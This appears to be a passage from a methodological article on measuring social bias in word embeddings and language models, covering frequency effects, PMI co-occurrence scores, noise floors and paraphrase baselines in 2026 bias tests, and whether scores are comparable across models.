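To test whether common words score as more masculine because they occur in more masculine contexts, the researchers shuffled all 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia at random and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its context, along with any stereotypes. The scores still leaned further towards men as words became more common. Their explanation is that embeddings encode frequency and that male words are more common than female ones. Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8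 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences of the word remained, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. Because the deletions were random, the words around "he" kept roughly the same proportions. In GloVe, making "he" rare enough gave "war" and "battle" a stronger female lean than "hostess". In fastText, every group of words leaned female. They also found similar effects for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor".

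Training texts differ in how often they mention men, so embeddings trained on two texts could learn the same stereotypes and still get different scores. SAME does not correct for this, because rescaling a model's word scores changes neither their signs nor their order. The shuffled embedding's lean towards "he" is wrong as a measurement of stereotypes in the text, though it would still affect a search tool, as any chance association does.

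### Counting words that occur together

For studying texts, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed a score that needs no embedding. It counts how often a target t occurs within ten words of the female words A and the male words B:

bias(t) = log [ P(t | A) / P(t | B) ]

P(t | A) is the proportion of words near female words that are t. The formula is the difference between two pointwise mutual information (PMI) values. PMI compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would by chance. The score for "nurse" in Wikipedia is 1.316, so "nurse" is 3.73 (e^1.316) times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

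The score also comes with a confidence interval. If the target is rare among the surrounding words, the standard error is approximately

√(1/f_A + 1/f_B)

where f_A and f_B are the numbers of times the target occurs near the female and male words. With invented counts of 400 and 100, the standard error is 0.112, and the 95% interval for "nurse" would run from 3.0 to 4.6 times as likely.

Valentini and colleagues compared each occupation's score with the percentage of women in that job. The correlation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe. In the later experiment with shuffled text, the PMI score did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

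They also found most occupations significantly biased by PMI. When they instead used word2vec and reshuffled the gendered words between the two lists, only two occupations were significant. They attribute this to the short word lists, but the two tests also measure different things. The PMI test checks whether "nurse" occurs near these particular female words more often than expected by chance. The reshuffling test checks whether the two groups of gendered words differ consistently. The PMI interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats every occurrence as independent, even though a single article about a nurse may contain dozens.

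PMI misses indirect associations, such as those between words linked only through synonyms, so it needs longer word lists. It also cannot replace a bias score for BERT or GPT-2, because it measures associations in the training text, not the associations a model learned from that text.

### Noise floors in tests of language models

Tests of current language models face a similar problem, and two studies from 2026 address it by measuring how much a result varies when nothing relevant has changed. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) compared ten open models in English and seven other languages. The test had 362 items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. An item scores above 0.5 if the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped continuation.

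The average was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language, by between 0.007 (Spanish) and 0.030 (Hindi). To see how much of this was noise, Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back. Rewording alone moved a model's average by about 0.008, which he calls the noise floor. The drop in Spanish is therefore no larger than rewording produces, but the drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili are clearly larger.

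Even a real drop in the score did not mean less bias. In six of the seven languages, the items' average distance from 0.5 was 0.11 to 0.16, compared with 0.12 in English. In Hindi it was 0.08, which Kumar attributes to longer sentences. Items' English scores correlated at 0.48 with their scores after rewording, but at only 0.23 with their scores after translation. The models still had preferences in the other languages, but these differed from the English ones and cancelled out more in the average. Trustworthiness is meant to exclude this flaw, which appeared even though the score runs from 0 to 1 in every language.

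*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examined tests that change one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and count how often the answer changes. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% figure could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias if reported alone.

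They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice with 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models. As a baseline, they used paraphrases that changed about as many words as each edit under test. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for more colourful language and none for gender. With so few descriptions, this does not show that gender had no effect. The method did detect bias in a larger test. Across 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would answer "professor" by about 0.5. The answer itself rarely changed, only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, so counting changed answers would have made the effect look negligible.

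Embedding scores could borrow a noise floor and a baseline from these designs. Replacing "woman, female" with other words for the same group would give each model's noise floor, the amount its score varies with word choice. If the replacement typically changes a model's SAME score by 0.04, a difference of 0.03 between two models means little. The baseline could come from word pairs unrelated to gender, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday". If job titles score as high on those pairs as on "he" and "she", the score shows nothing specific to gender.

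Researchers could also compare each job title across the two models, as Kumar did with translated items, instead of comparing only the averages. This would show whether two models with equal scores share the same stereotypes. Kumar also added shifts of known size to his data to see which ones the test would detect. With about 360 items, it detected a shift of 0.04 in 70% of runs and a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. WEAT's lists often have eight words per group, so many published differences between models may be too small to detect with lists that short.

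### Do these methods make models comparable?

The Bayesian model does not satisfy magnitude comparability. It estimates average cosine distances, and the range of a difference between such averages depends on the embedding model's vectors, as does the range of WEAT's word score. Longer word lists would narrow the intervals, but the estimates for different embedding models would still be on different scales. The single number that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak suggest has the same problem.

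The two approaches can be combined, though. A researcher could fit a hierarchical model to SAME's word scores, which have the same limits in every embedding model, and report intervals instead of a single average. The bias direction depends on the attribute words, so the researcher would have to resample those words and recalculate the direction each time. Otherwise the intervals would leave out the instability that Zhang and colleagues found.

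PMI scores can be compared between texts even though they have no maximum, because a ratio such as "3.73 times as likely" means the same in any text. For this purpose, a common unit is more useful than a fixed range.

Noise floors and reliability studies cannot replace a common scale, but they test how much a score depends on the way it was measured, which magnitude comparability ignores. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used a bias score that runs from −1 to 1 for every model and question format. On one gender test, the result still depended mainly on the question format. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.75 when it had to choose between two options, but at most 0.13 in either direction when it judged each option separately.

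Reporting each model's bias as a multiple of its own noise floor would repeat the mistake in WEAT's effect size. If two models both have a gap of 0.06, but rewording moves the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.06, the first would appear three times as biased. A noise floor can show whether a difference between two scores is likely to be real, but measuring the size of that difference requires a scale that does not depend on how noisy each model is.
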